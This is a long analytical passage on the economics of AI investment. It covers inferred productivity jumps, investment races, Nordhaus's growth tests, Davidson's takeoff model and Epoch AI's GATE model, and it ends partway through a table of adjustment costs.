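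I don't find this convincing, because not knowing the chance of a jump is no reason to flip the coin once a year. Flipping it every six months would be just as justified and would allow four jumps instead of two. Weighted by the paper's probabilities, the investment share after 2030 averages 4.6% of GDP. If the chance of a jump were 10% a year instead of 50%, the average would be 2.2%.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the scenario without further jumps the most useful one for decisions and treats the other two as tail scenarios. In the model, however, at least one further jump is 75% likely. The brief's reading seems better, since the spending data provide no direct evidence about whether the first jump will repeat.

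### How solid the 2.7 is

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Wachter and Wachter calculated the results for late construction and longer-lived hardware, and the others come from putting different inputs into their formulas.

| Assumption | Inferred jump |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7 |
| Most of the building happens late in 2024–2027 | 3.4–5.0 |
| Spending by xAI and specialist data-centre firms counts too | 2.9 |
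| AI hardware loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| The required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| Firms already expected the 50% odds when they invested | 1.9 |
| A race between firms raised spending by half | 1.9 |
| A race between firms tripled spending | 1.2 |

The baseline assumes that firms expanded in 2024 and spent the next three years on replacement. If they expanded mostly in 2026 and 2027, as the figures suggest, less of the money went to replacement and more to new capacity, which raises the estimate.

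The 25% depreciation rate corresponds to a useful life of four years. Most companies assume five to six years in their accounts, although Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers in 2025 because AI was developing quickly. The 15% alternative combines longer-lived chips with buildings that last for decades. With a jump of 2.2, the three AI output shares are 8%, 17% and 31%. The authors prefer to keep the jump at 2.7 in this case because they say it represents a real change in productivity. That is hard to reconcile with their method, which uses spending as the only evidence for the size of the jump.

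The assumption about what firms expected could matter even more. In the model, firms learn only in 2028 that further jumps are likely. In reality, the same firms have been signing contracts for years ahead, and some of their spending is probably preparation for better AI. If they assumed the 50% odds all along, a jump of 1.9 is enough to explain what they spent. The later jumps also shrink, because the model makes them the same size as the first. The AI output share after two of them is then about 18% instead of 39%.

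The choice of a 15% required return has a limited effect on the conclusions. A lower required return also makes firms build more, so cheap capital could explain part of the boom. It cannot explain all of it, because investors would have had to accept a loss of about 4% a year. Across the cited range of required returns, 10% to 25%, the minimum share of output that AI must produce runs from 7% to 10%. The investment share stays close to 1.7% because it comes from the spending data.

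### If the firms are wrong

The argument so far assumes that firms invest sensibly. Jessica Wachter called this an a priori assumption and said it would be a problem for the paper if firms were just wasting money. She defended it by saying that the largest American companies have allocated capital quite well over the past 20 years. She also acknowledged that the model leaves out bailouts. A firm that expects a government rescue can justify an investment with a smaller gain.

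For the spending to pay off without further jumps, yearly earnings on AI capital have to rise from about $250 billion to $680 billion by around 2030, and $441 billion of that only covers replacement. Recent results are mixed. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply. Over the past year, however, Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day. Some of the demand also comes from AI labs that the large cloud companies partly own, a form of circular financing that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has warned about, according to Fortune (2026).

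AI spending is usually compared to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Jessica Wachter accepts that firms laid too much cable, but notes that all of it is in use today. Excess AI hardware is less likely to be used later, because most of the money goes into chips that may be obsolete within a few years, whereas unused fibre still worked when demand grew.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows how a boom could have lasting effects even if it rests on excessive optimism. AI capital shifts income towards its owners, who save much of it, and their savings can support a permanently larger capital stock. If share prices fall before the capital stock reaches a certain size, the economy returns to where it started, but if they fall later, the capital stays. Today's spending could then be a reasonable guide to the future investment share, even though the beliefs behind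 it were wrong.

### Racing to be the winner

Firms can also overinvest without misjudging the technology. If one company will end up with most of the market, each may build as if it will be that company, so that together they build more than customers will use. Wachter and Wachter raise this objection themselves, citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1980 work on winner-take-all research races.

They respond by repeating the calculation for each firm as if that firm expected to be the only survivor. The inferred jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. All five jumps are large, so the overall result does not come from adding up plans that cannot all succeed.

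This answers only part of the objection. A firm that expects to take its rivals' customers will expand even if AI has not improved. In the model, a company that expects its business to double will double its capital, and that alone would account for Amazon's figure of 2.0.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates how large the effect could be. It models a contest for a few dominant positions, using data from company accounts and disclosed deals. Investment comes out at about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, and at about three times that level if demand responds less to lower prices. If actual spending is too high by the same factors, the inferred jump falls to 1.9 or 1.2, and AI investment eventually settles at about 1.2% or 0.8% of GDP. This conversion is rough, because what is best for society can differ from what would be profitable without a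 race. Still, racing looks like the most serious threat to the 2.7, and the higher estimate would remove most of the productivity gain. (Firms may also have reasons to invest too little, which would push the other way.)

### What counts as the AI sector

The model counts everything the five firms' capital produces as AI output, including ordinary cloud computing, online advertising and Amazon's deliveries. This is why its AI sector already accounts for 3% of output in 2022. Korinek and McKelvey's narrower measure was still below 1% in 2025, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

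Removing the other businesses would make the jump larger but the sector smaller. If half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continued at the same rate, the inferred jump would rise to 4.4. The AI output share would then be about 7% instead of 8% without further jumps, but nearly 60% instead of 39% after two more. The high scenarios therefore depend heavily on how much of the 2022 spending is counted as AI.

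The paper also compares worldwide spending with American GDP. This leaves the 2.7 unchanged if the foreign part stays constant, but it inflates the investment shares. Counting 70% of the five firms' capital as American, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, lowers them from 1.7%, 4.1% and 8.4% to about 1.2%, 3.0% and 6.6%. Spending by other American builders would offset a little of this reduction.

These calculations hold output outside AI at its 2022 level, which isolates AI's contribution but again makes its share too high. If the rest of the economy grows by 19% by 2030, as the authors expect in normal times, the investment shares fall further, to about 1.1%, 2.6% and 5.8%. AI could also make other industries more productive. Jessica Wachter agreed that leaving this out underestimates the GDP gains. Including this effect would also lower the AI shares, because the rest of the economy would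 be larger.

A harder problem is that the model values all of the AI sector's output at the old price, even after two further jumps, when the sector produces 20 times as much as in 2022. If AI services became that abundant, customers would probably pay much less for each one, especially if they needed human work or physical goods to use them. According to the paper, its uncertainty about further jumps covers this possibility. That works if a jump means a rise in what AI can earn, but a large rise in what AI can do might increase its earnings, and the investment they justify, by much less.

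### Interest rates and the equity premium

The calculations so far assume that investors will supply any amount of money at a required return of 15%. Wachter and Wachter separately calculate how the prospect of further jumps would change returns in an economy where people decide how much to save. People who expect to be richer save less, which pushes interest rates up, but uncertainty about the future makes them save more, which cancels part of the increase. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, also rises. Shares in AI would do best when people are rich and need the money least, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

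With moderately cautious investors, the safe interest rate rises from 3.6% to between 3.8% and 4.2%, depending on the scenario. The equity premium rises by at most 0.6 percentage points if the AI sector stays the same size after 2030. The increase of about three points in the paper's abstract applies only if AI eventually becomes the entire economy. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the model's equity premium without AI is 0.4%, compared with the 5% used elsewhere in the paper.

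Higher required returns would reduce investment somewhat. If the required return on AI capital rose from 15% to 18.5%, firms would want about 12% less of that capital and would invest about 12% less each year. Government bond yields might rise less than the safe rate, since faster growth makes public debt easier to repay.

Other models produce different results. Caballero finds that interest rates rise during the optimistic build-up but end up lower once the capital is in place, because its owners save so much. Windfall Trust cites work by Chow and colleagues in which AI strongly affects interest rates but could raise or lower the equity premium, partly because misaligned AI might destroy the value of shares. Wachter and Wachter's model includes ordinary economic disasters but not ones caused by AI.

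## What happens if AI costs keep growing faster than the economy

Capital expenditure by the five largest data-centre builders rose by 69% in 2025, and the forecasts that Wachter and Wachter use show it roughly doubling in 2026. US GDP grows by about 4% a year including inflation. No kind of spending can outgrow the economy indefinitely, because its share of output would eventually pass 100%. So AI spending must eventually grow more slowly, or the economy must grow faster.

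### When a fast-improving industry takes a larger share

The best-known analysis of this problem, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), predates the current AI boom. Nordhaus asked whether progress in computing could push economic growth above 20% a year, his threshold for a "singularity". The figures below come from the working-paper version, Nordhaus (2015).

Imagine an economy with two industries, information and handicrafts. Productivity rises quickly in information and barely at all in handicrafts, so information gets cheaper by comparison every year and people buy more of it. Whether they also spend more on it depends on the elasticity of substitution:

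growth of (information spending ÷ handicraft spending) = (elasticity − 1) × gap in productivity growth

With an elasticity of 1.25 and a gap of 10 percentage points, the ratio grows by 2.5% a year. Nordhaus checked the formula against computers, which made up about 2.0% of spending in 2000. It gives a share of 2.6% a decade later, almost exactly the actual figure. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same technical progress would shrink the ratio by 2.5% a year.

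Falling prices can therefore reduce the share of spending that goes to compute while the quantity of compute soars. Suppose compute becomes 25% cheaper every year relative to everything else. After ten years, measured against the rest of the economy:

| Elasticity | Quantity of compute | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 times as much | down 44% |
| 1 | 18 times as much | unchanged |
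| 1.25 | 36 times as much | doubled |

Something like the case in the top row has happened before. Between 1990 and 2012, the quantity of computers in US businesses, adjusted for quality, grew more than tenfold relative to output, while computers' share of the value of all private capital fell from 0.7% to 0.5%.

So far in the AI boom, spending on compute has risen as its price has fallen. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that a dollar bought about 30% more compute in 2025 than in 2024, and that the quantity of compute roughly tripled. If the lower price explained the whole increase, the elasticity would be above 4. But better models and higher expectations probably explain most of it, so these figures are little help in predicting how cheaper chips alone would affect spending.

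The same rule applies to production, where companies combine computers with workers. If the elasticity is above 1, capital earns a rising share of income and economic growth accelerates. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10% a year, growth starts to rise sharply after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% a year around the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

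### Nordhaus's tests, then and now

Nordhaus ran seven tests for signs of this process in American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows some of the same data series and grades how strongly each points to explosive growth.

| Test | Nordhaus (2015) | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper? | No, slightly less | Not tracked |
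| Is productivity growth accelerating? | No, it averaged 1.3% a year and drifted down | Neutral |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong |
| Are capital goods getting cheaper at a faster rate? | No, the decline relative to wages slowed | Not tracked |
| Is capital growing faster than output? | No | Left out |
| Is information capital a growing part of all capital? | Yes for software and research, no for computers | Strong for software and research, mild for equipment |
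| Is wage growth accelerating? | No, it slowed after 2000 | Not tracked |

Two of Nordhaus's seven tests were positive. He extended both trends and found that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100 and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Software, research and other intellectual property made up only 6.4% of private capital in 2012, up from 4.6% in 1990.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each series with its 2010 level, so a share can earn the top grade, "strong", by continuing to rise at its old pace. Both capital's share and the software and research share earned the grade this way. The clearest change of direction is in information equipment, whose share of business equipment fell between 1990 and 2012 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

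Capital's share of income was already rising in 2000, long before firms had AI agents, and Nordhaus noted that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) nevertheless calls a fall in labour's share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. The lab dropped the capital-to-output ratio as a test because it could move either way, and explosive growth would eventually require it to fall.

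A deeper problem is that the tests look for a slow shift along a fixed elasticity. *Data-Driven Automation* describes an economy where the elasticity between capital and labour starts below 1 and growth still runs away. Firms accumulate data, which does not wear out and makes machines more productive at individual tasks. Because machines can fully replace people within a task, these productivity gains eventually outweigh the bottlenecks between tasks. If that is right, decades of evidence of poor substitution would give little warning of runaway growth.

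### The argument that AI becomes unaffordable

Martens applied Nordhaus's reasoning to AI spending in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, first published as a working paper by the Brussels think tank Bruegel on 9 October 2024. Martens argued that if the biggest models kept growing at their current pace, AI investment would matter for the whole economy within five years and become unaffordable within ten.

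The calculation starts from an estimate that the cost of training the largest models grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year from 2016 to 2023. The paper also gives this as 240% growth a year, but a factor of 2.4 is growth of 140%. Martens puts the computing infrastructure behind GPT-4 at up to $800 million at the end of 2023, projects that figure forward at a similar growth rate, and multiplies by five to allow for competing firms.

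| | End of 2023 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one leading model | $0.12 billion | $60 billion | $6 trillion |
| Infrastructure for five firms | $4 billion | $2.5 trillion | $250 trillion |
| Infrastructure ÷ gross world product | below 0.01% | 1.7% | 160% |

The paper mistakenly gives 7% of world GDP for 2030. The projected cost of $2.5 trillion is 7% of the world's *investment* that year, but only 1.7% of its output. The 2035 figure is correctly given as a share of output. AI costs would therefore go from a noticeable share of output to an impossible one in five years, almost entirely through compounding.

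Two years later, Martens's starting level looks far too low and the growth rate too high. On that path, the five firms' infrastructure would be worth about $60 billion at the end of 2026, while world AI investment in 2026 alone is around $1 trillion. Spending has never grown by a factor of 2.5 a year during this boom. That is the growth rate for the cost of the largest single training runs, which could grow much faster than total AI spending for a while because they were a small part of it in 2023.

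Martens also estimates how much AI investment the economy could support. If digital firms invest $1 trillion in AI and this raises productivity by 3% in the other 90% of the economy, total output rises by 2.7%. If the digital firms capture half of that gain, they break even only if the economy produces at least about $74 trillion a year. The advanced economies together produce about $75 trillion, so Martens considers $1 trillion a credible limit on investment.

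The world has now reached that amount, and the largest firms plan to spend more next year. The calculation is too strict because it compares an investment that lasts several years with a single year of benefits. If the gain lasted four years, about as long as the chips, an economy of roughly $19 trillion would be enough, ignoring interest. The 3% is still a demanding assumption. Firms that invest $1 trillion every year also need customers to keep finding new uses for what it buys.

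Martens describes three ways this could end:

- Investment dries up because the returns don't cover the costs. (In earlier "AI winters" it dried up because the technology stopped improving.)
- AI learns to automate the work of automation itself, and growth accelerates enough to pay for the spending. Martens thinks this less likely.
- Better chips, software and model designs deliver the same progress for less money, or a different kind of AI replaces today's models. Martens considers this sort of middle course the most likely.

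He also expects spending to continue for some time after it stops making economic sense, because firms fear missing out and the United States and China see AI as a military technology. *The Incongruent Economics of AI*, Markus' Academy's summary of his talk that December, repeats that investment costs will be a choke point even in the most optimistic scenarios.

AI investment can be unaffordable because the world can't produce enough to supply it, or because investors can't earn their money back. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, predicts that the data-centre boom will collapse, and counts the $5 trillion of investment planned for 2026–2030 among the bottlenecks. Spread over five years, that is only about 0.8% of gross world product a year, so the world can easily produce that many data centres. The boom could still end while the investment share is small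 if the data centres' owners can't earn their money back.

### How long the share could keep rising

The time a growing share takes to reach a given level is

years = ln(target share ÷ current share) ÷ ln((1 + spending growth) ÷ (1 + output growth))

The table starts from the highest current estimate for the United States, 1.9% of GDP in 2026. The lowest spending growth rate, 33%, is roughly the average for the five largest builders from 2020 to 2025. The middle rate, 76%, is the 2026 growth in AI capital expenditure estimated in AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending*. The highest, 150%, is equivalent to Martens's factor of 2.5. All growth rates include inflation.

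| Spending growth | Output growth | Years to 5% | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4% | 3.9 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 33% | 30% | 42 | 73 | 174 |
| 76% | 4% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 76% | 30% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 13 |
| 150% | 4% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 150% | 30% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.1 |

Starting from the world share of 0.8% instead adds between one and three and a half years to the rows with 4% output growth.

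Martens's ten-year limit holds at 76% growth, even starting from the lower world share. Output growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented, but if spending keeps growing by 76%, it delays the 10% mark only from 3.2 years to 5.5. Faster output growth makes a large difference only when its rate is close to that of spending, as in the second row. That row is the least realistic, because companies that saw the economy growing by 30% a year would have good reason to invest faster than before.

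More likely, spending growth will slow. AllianceBernstein estimates that it has already fallen from 85% in 2024 and expects it to keep falling until 2030. If the growth rate fell by a third every year from 76%, the American share would peak at about 5% in 2033. Even the most optimistic figure AllianceBernstein cites, a technology CEO's suggestion of $4 trillion in 2030, would be less than 3% of gross world product and would require growth of about 41% a year.

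The peak share of output spent on AI depends heavily on how quickly spending growth slows, which can't be determined from past spending. Some models instead assume a rate at which spending rises and a level at which it stops rising, while others calculate how much investment would be worthwhile.

### The share in DICE-AI

DICE-AI, the model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, takes the second approach. It adds an AI sector to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. A social planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI capital to maximise people's welfare over time. AI speeds up research and automates tasks, which raises capital's share of income towards a ceiling. The planner adds AI capital only until another dollar would raise welfare just as much if spent elsewhere, so the share of output going to AI cannot keep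 rising indefinitely as it does in an extrapolation.

The paper considers one scenario in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which it brings a new industrial revolution. Without AI, growth in GDP per person would decline to 1.8% a year by 2100.

| | Growth per person in 2100 | AI investment share in 2100, little climate policy | Same, warming limited to 2°C |
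|---|---|---|---|
| AI like earlier information technology | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 4.1% | 5.1% | 12.7% |

Climate policy raises the optimal rate of AI investment, even though AI adds to emissions. Warming destroys part of future output, including some of what AI would have produced, so preventing it makes AI capital more valuable. The effect is largest when growth is rapid and runs on dirty energy, because warming then does the most damage.

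The best AI investment share falls at first and rises later, rather than climbing slowly from today's level to 12.7%. In the industrial-revolution case, it starts very high. The paper's figures for spending on cutting emissions, and for the ratio of that spending to AI investment, imply at least $14 trillion of AI investment in 2025 under the best carbon tax. Actual world spending on AI was only around $1 trillion in 2026. In the milder case, the best share is about 2% in 2050, close to what the United States already spends.

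These shares depend on assumptions that have little to do with AI itself. The growth rate in the second case copies the acceleration seen in three past industrial revolutions. In the model, AI capital wears out at the same rate as all other capital, but chips lose their value much faster. A realistic rate would force the planner to spend more on replacement or accept less AI. The AI sector also has the same underlying productivity trend as the rest of the economy, so the model largely leaves out the rapid fall in computing prices that Nordhaus's analysis depends on.

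## Davidson's takeoff model: spending that rises by assumption

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how quickly AI could take over human work, and sets the path of AI spending by assumption. An earlier framework, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, had capped spending on a single training run at 1% of US GDP. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added paths for chips, chip research and software research, and connected them to economic growth. He defines takeoff as the period in which AI goes from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to all of it, which takes about five years with his best guesses for every input.

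### How spending feeds on itself

The model measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × software efficiency

In the model, AI can do more tasks as training runs get larger. In the best-guess case, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, after a training run of 10^32 operations. Doing all of them takes 10^36 operations, ten thousand times as many. Both figures assume the efficiency of 2020 software.

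Automation feeds back into training in three ways. AI speeds up chip research, which makes computing cheaper, and software research, which gets more out of each operation. It also raises economic output, so a fixed share of output buys more compute. For example, if AI takes over 20% of tasks and people move to the other 80%, each remaining task gets 25% more workers and output rises by roughly 25%. AI spending then rises by the same proportion, even if its share of output stays fixed.

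In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, ordinary production, chip research and software research each combine capital, human labour and compute, and a shortage of any one limits what the others can add. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI for all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold until the economy had more machines and buildings, but could speed up chip research a hundredfold.

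### Starting shares and the wake-up

Spending accelerates at "wake-up", when governments, investors and large firms grasp what AI could be worth. In the model, this happens once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that the automation would be profitable and take less than a year if organisations made it a priority. About half of world output goes to labour, so 6% of tasks corresponds to roughly $3 trillion a year.

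The shares in the table are dollar amounts from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, most of them for 2021 or 2022, divided by a world output of $100 trillion.

| Spending on | Starting amount | Share of world output | Yearly growth before wake-up | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $10 million | 0.00001% | 111% (forecast to 2030) | 164% at first, 25% later |
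| AI chips | $20 billion | 0.02% | 35% | 25% |
| Chip research | $70 billion | 0.07% | 4% | 19% |
| Software research | $10–20 billion | 0.01–0.02% | 22% | 28% |

(Davidson quotes continuously compounded rates, which are lower. His 22% for chips, for instance, is 25% over a full year.)

The training run grows fastest because developers can give it a larger share of the world's existing chips. Once that share reaches its limit, the run grows only as fast as the chip supply. The growth rates for AI chips before and after wake-up aren't directly comparable. The 35% rate before wake-up is the growth of the AI chip market, which Davidson thinks came partly from taking factory capacity away from other chips. The 25% rate after wake-up is his estimate of how fast the world could expand total chip production.

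Davidson calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For the chip figure, he averaged evidence from the chip maker TSMC's growth, munitions production in the Second World War and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. For chip research, he looked at American defence and space research after the war and recent research budgets at firms such as Nvidia.

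### The ceilings

Davidson lets spending on compute rise to 10% of world output. He says roughly 60% of output now goes to wages, and reasons that a similar share might go to renting chips once AI does the work of human brains. He then cuts the figure to 10% because running AI has other costs and a shortage of physical inputs could make cognitive work less valuable. He doesn't quantify either reason for this very large cut. The argument also concerns rent, which is income for chip owners and can differ from what they invest in new chips.

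The largest training run can use at most about 10% of the world's compute, for example 30% of all chips for four months. Together with the first ceiling, this limits one run to 1% of world output. Bio Anchors' limit was about a quarter of that, but Davidson expects such a run to happen when AI already generates tens of trillions of dollars.

The full report caps spending on chip research at 3% of world output, while the summary caps it at 1%. The 3% figure assumes that research spending grows in proportion to chip sales. Davidson took research to be one-sixth of sales, which gives $5 trillion on future sales of $30 trillion, and halved the result because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research today. But sales of $30 trillion fit a compute ceiling of 30% of output, a figure that still appears in parts of the text, and the amounts he cites for research and sales ($70 billion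 and $550 billion) put research closer to one-eighth of sales. With a 10% compute ceiling and research at one-eighth of sales, the same argument gives about 1.3% of output, so the summary's figure seems more consistent with the rest of the model.

Chip research also shows how slowly these shares approach their ceilings. At 19% a year, $70 billion becomes $2.5 trillion, or 3% of today's output, in about 21 years. If output grows by 3% a year, the ceiling rises too, and the share takes 19 years to go from 0.07% to the 1% ceiling and about 27 years to reach 3%.

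### How much the ramp and the ceilings matter

In the model, takeoff is usually over long before then. Davidson notes that AI can typically do all cognitive tasks before spending on compute reaches 10% of output. Raising that ceiling would therefore change little in a typical run, and lowering it would slow takeoff only if spending reached the lower ceiling before takeoff ended.

The speed of the ramp matters more, but not by much. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate how much each source multiplies effective compute in a year:

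| Source | Past decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | ×3.2 | ×2.0 |
| Cheaper computing | ×1.3 | ×1.6 |
| Better software | ×2.5 | ×6.3 |
| All three | ×10 | ×20 |

Spending was the largest source of growth in effective compute over the past decade, but software becomes the largest once AI helps with the research. In the slides' median case, going from 20% to full automation requires about 3,000 times more effective compute, which takes 2.7 years at the takeoff growth rate. It would take 3.5 years if spending stopped growing and the other two sources kept their pace, or 2.3 years if spending kept growing as fast as it did in the past decade.

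Without AI's help in research, takeoff lasts about 7.5 years in Davidson's simpler calculation, and the spending ramp has a larger effect. He would be surprised if chip production grew by less than about 11% or more than 49% a year. Growth at the lower rate would lengthen takeoff to 8.6 years, and growth at the higher rate would shorten it to 6.3. Takeoff length depends more on how much developers can increase the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. The 7.5-year figure assumes they can increase it tenfold. If they couldn't increase it at all, takeoff would last ten years, and if they could increase it a hundredfold, five or six.

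Faster growth in chip research spending helps little at first, because progress depends on all the research done so far. When yearly spending starts to grow by 19% instead of 4%, the accumulated total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10% a year. Tripling the research budget at once would work much faster because it would triple the total's growth rate, say from 5% to 15% a year, although duplicated effort would waste part of the money. Davidson worries that leaving out such a jump makes his forecast too slow.

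None of the spending ramps is among the seven inputs that Davidson considers most important for takeoff speed. The most important is the compute needed for full automation. Cutting its median by a factor of 100,000 moves the median date from 2043 to 2034 and shortens takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. By comparison, letting training budgets grow faster than in Bio Anchors brings the date forward by about two years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents an online version of the model that Epoch coded, where readers can change the inputs.

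### Spending since 2023

Actual spending has risen much faster than Davidson assumed. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, capital expenditure by the five largest data-centre builders grows by 71% a year from 2023 to 2026. At the 25% a year that the model assumes, it would reach $293 billion in 2026 instead of $755 billion.

The comparison is a little unfair to Davidson because his 25% refers to growth in the number of chips the world can make, whereas capital expenditure also includes buildings, warehouses and higher prices. AI chip production can also grow faster than 25% by taking factory capacity from other products. But the gap is just as clear in compute. With 25% more chips a year and computing per dollar doubling every three years, the model's total compute initially grows by about 57% a year after wake-up. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI compute grew by 214% in 2025.

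Davidson also cited forecasts that the AI chip market would grow fifteenfold by 2030, to about $300 billion. World AI investment is around $1 trillion in 2026. If IT equipment makes up two thirds of that, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, the world is spending roughly $670 billion a year on equipment, more than twice the chip forecast for 2030.

The wake-up rule is harder to check. Korinek and McKelvey put the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, far below $3 trillion. But the rule depends on what AI could do after a year of adjustment, and nobody measures that. Either AI could already have automated 6% of cognitive tasks when spending took off, or investors acted on what they expected it to do later. Davidson allowed for the second possibility, writing that impressive demonstrations would probably wake people up well before the money arrived.

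An early boom doesn't necessarily make takeoff faster. If developers are already using a large part of the world's chips for their biggest training runs when AI reaches 20% of tasks, they have less room for a sudden jump afterwards. Davidson notes that scaling up early is one sure way to avoid such a jump, but it could also bring powerful AI sooner.

A fast takeoff in the model does not require a very high investment share. The 25% ramp would raise the share from today's 0.8% of gross world product to just over 2% after five years, the length of the best-guess takeoff, and to 10% after about 13 years.

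### Objections and replies

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. Its main criticisms concern AI progress more than spending. The reviewer argues that several of Davidson's estimates of the distance between 20% and full automation are only minimums, so averaging them understates the distance. If so, takeoff would be slower and spending would have more time to rise. Davidson's own range for this distance is wide, from 10 times more effective compute to 100 million times.

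The reviewer also wanted the model to include a cheaper way to reach the same abilities, in which developers train a smaller system and run it for longer on each task. This would shift spending from training AI to running it. Davidson estimates that including this option would move the model's forecast of full automation about five years earlier.

Another criticism is that the model allows no time for firms to put new AI to use. Davidson accepts this, but expects short delays in AI research and chip production, because those activities don't deal directly with the public. In his personal forecast, he lengthens takeoff by about 30% to account for such frictions. Delays elsewhere in the economy would also mean that automation raised output less, leaving less money for the next round of AI investment.

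Extra spending could also produce less progress than Davidson assumes if rival firms and governments secretly repeat each other's work. He ranks the penalty for duplicated research as the third most important input. A much harsher penalty delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the online version's best-guess settings. Davidson's simulations cover a range of penalties, but nobody has good data on how much research competing AI labs duplicate.

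The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012, or by looking for surprising predictions that could be checked by about 2027. The model's forecast of spending growth is one such prediction, and so far it has been much too low.

### Why the share is an input

More fundamentally, nobody in the model decides how much to invest. After wake-up, chip production would follow the same assumed ramp whether an extra dollar of chips earned five cents a year or five dollars. Investors would not cut back after a decade of losses or build faster in response to enormous profits. Higher output does raise the dollar amount invested, but the share of output rises at a speed Davidson chose, up to a ceiling he also chose.

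Davidson lists this among the model's limitations and says the model makes "hacky assumptions" about investment. He has also acknowledged that takeoff could be slower if AI firms captured too little of the value they create to pay for ever larger training runs. He considers incentives when choosing the numbers. For example, he argues that a developer about to spend $1 trillion on a training run should be willing to spend $500 billion on research that doubles computing per dollar. But the model doesn't include this reasoning, so a change in the returns to AI cannot change the share.

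Davidson assumes the 10% ceiling, so it isn't evidence that AI-driven growth would direct 10% of output into compute. The ceiling is close to the 12.7% in DICE-AI's highest case, but the two numbers don't support each other because only DICE-AI calculates its share. That calculation also depends on assumptions, but its result changes when AI becomes more or less profitable.

One advantage of Davidson's assumed ramp is that its growth rates reflect the years it takes to build chip factories, whereas DICE-AI's industrial-revolution case starts with many times the actual level of AI investment. Davidson's 2026 paper with Halperin and colleagues again fixes investment rates in advance, while a social planner chooses them in the model described in Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*.

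## The GATE model: the share a planner would choose

Davidson's model assumes how fast AI spending rises and the level at which it stops rising. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) uses his link between compute and automation but has a social planner choose the spending. With the default settings, the planner invests 20–24% of gross world product, or roughly $20–25 trillion, in AI from the first year. Actual world AI investment is about 0.8% of output in 2026. In the United States, spending on computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

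### What the planner decides

Every year the planner divides the world's output among five uses:

output = consumption + compute capital + hardware research + software research + other capital

Compute capital means chips, chip factories and data centres, and other capital means all remaining machines and buildings. The AI investment share in GATE is investment in compute capital plus the two kinds of research, divided by output. It has no separate item for electricity.

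The planner also decides how to divide the available compute between training AI and running it. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes how a computer finds the best plan. It starts with a guess for every year and adjusts it in whatever direction raises people's welfare, until further changes stop helping. The procedure does not require the first year's spending to match what the world actually spends.

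The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that with sufficiently complete markets, private investors would choose the same plan as the planner, except for research whose benefits spill over to others. He also calls some of the cost assumptions controversial, and the cost of building compute quickly could well be one of them.

### The price of building quickly

At the start of 2025, a dollar buys hardware that can do 10^18 operations a year, based on a price of about $40,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip. Compute wears out at 30% a year, compared with 6.5% for other capital.

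The planner can't buy unlimited hardware at this price, because chip factories take time to build and suppliers charge more when everyone orders at once. GATE represents this with adjustment costs. If *g* is the value of new hardware divided by the value of the existing stock, the default settings give

spending on compute = stock × [(1 + 2*g*)^4 − 1] ÷ 8

spending on other capital = stock × (*g* + *g*² ÷ 2)

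The 2 in the first formula is a timescale in years, based on 635 chip-factory projects that mostly took 1.6 to 2.2 years to reach production. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that chips are much harder to scale up than ordinary machines. The table shows what the formulas imply, including replacing worn-out assets.

| Change in the stock over a year | Cost of $1 of new compute hardware | Cost of $1 of other new capital |
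|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $2.31 | $1.03 |
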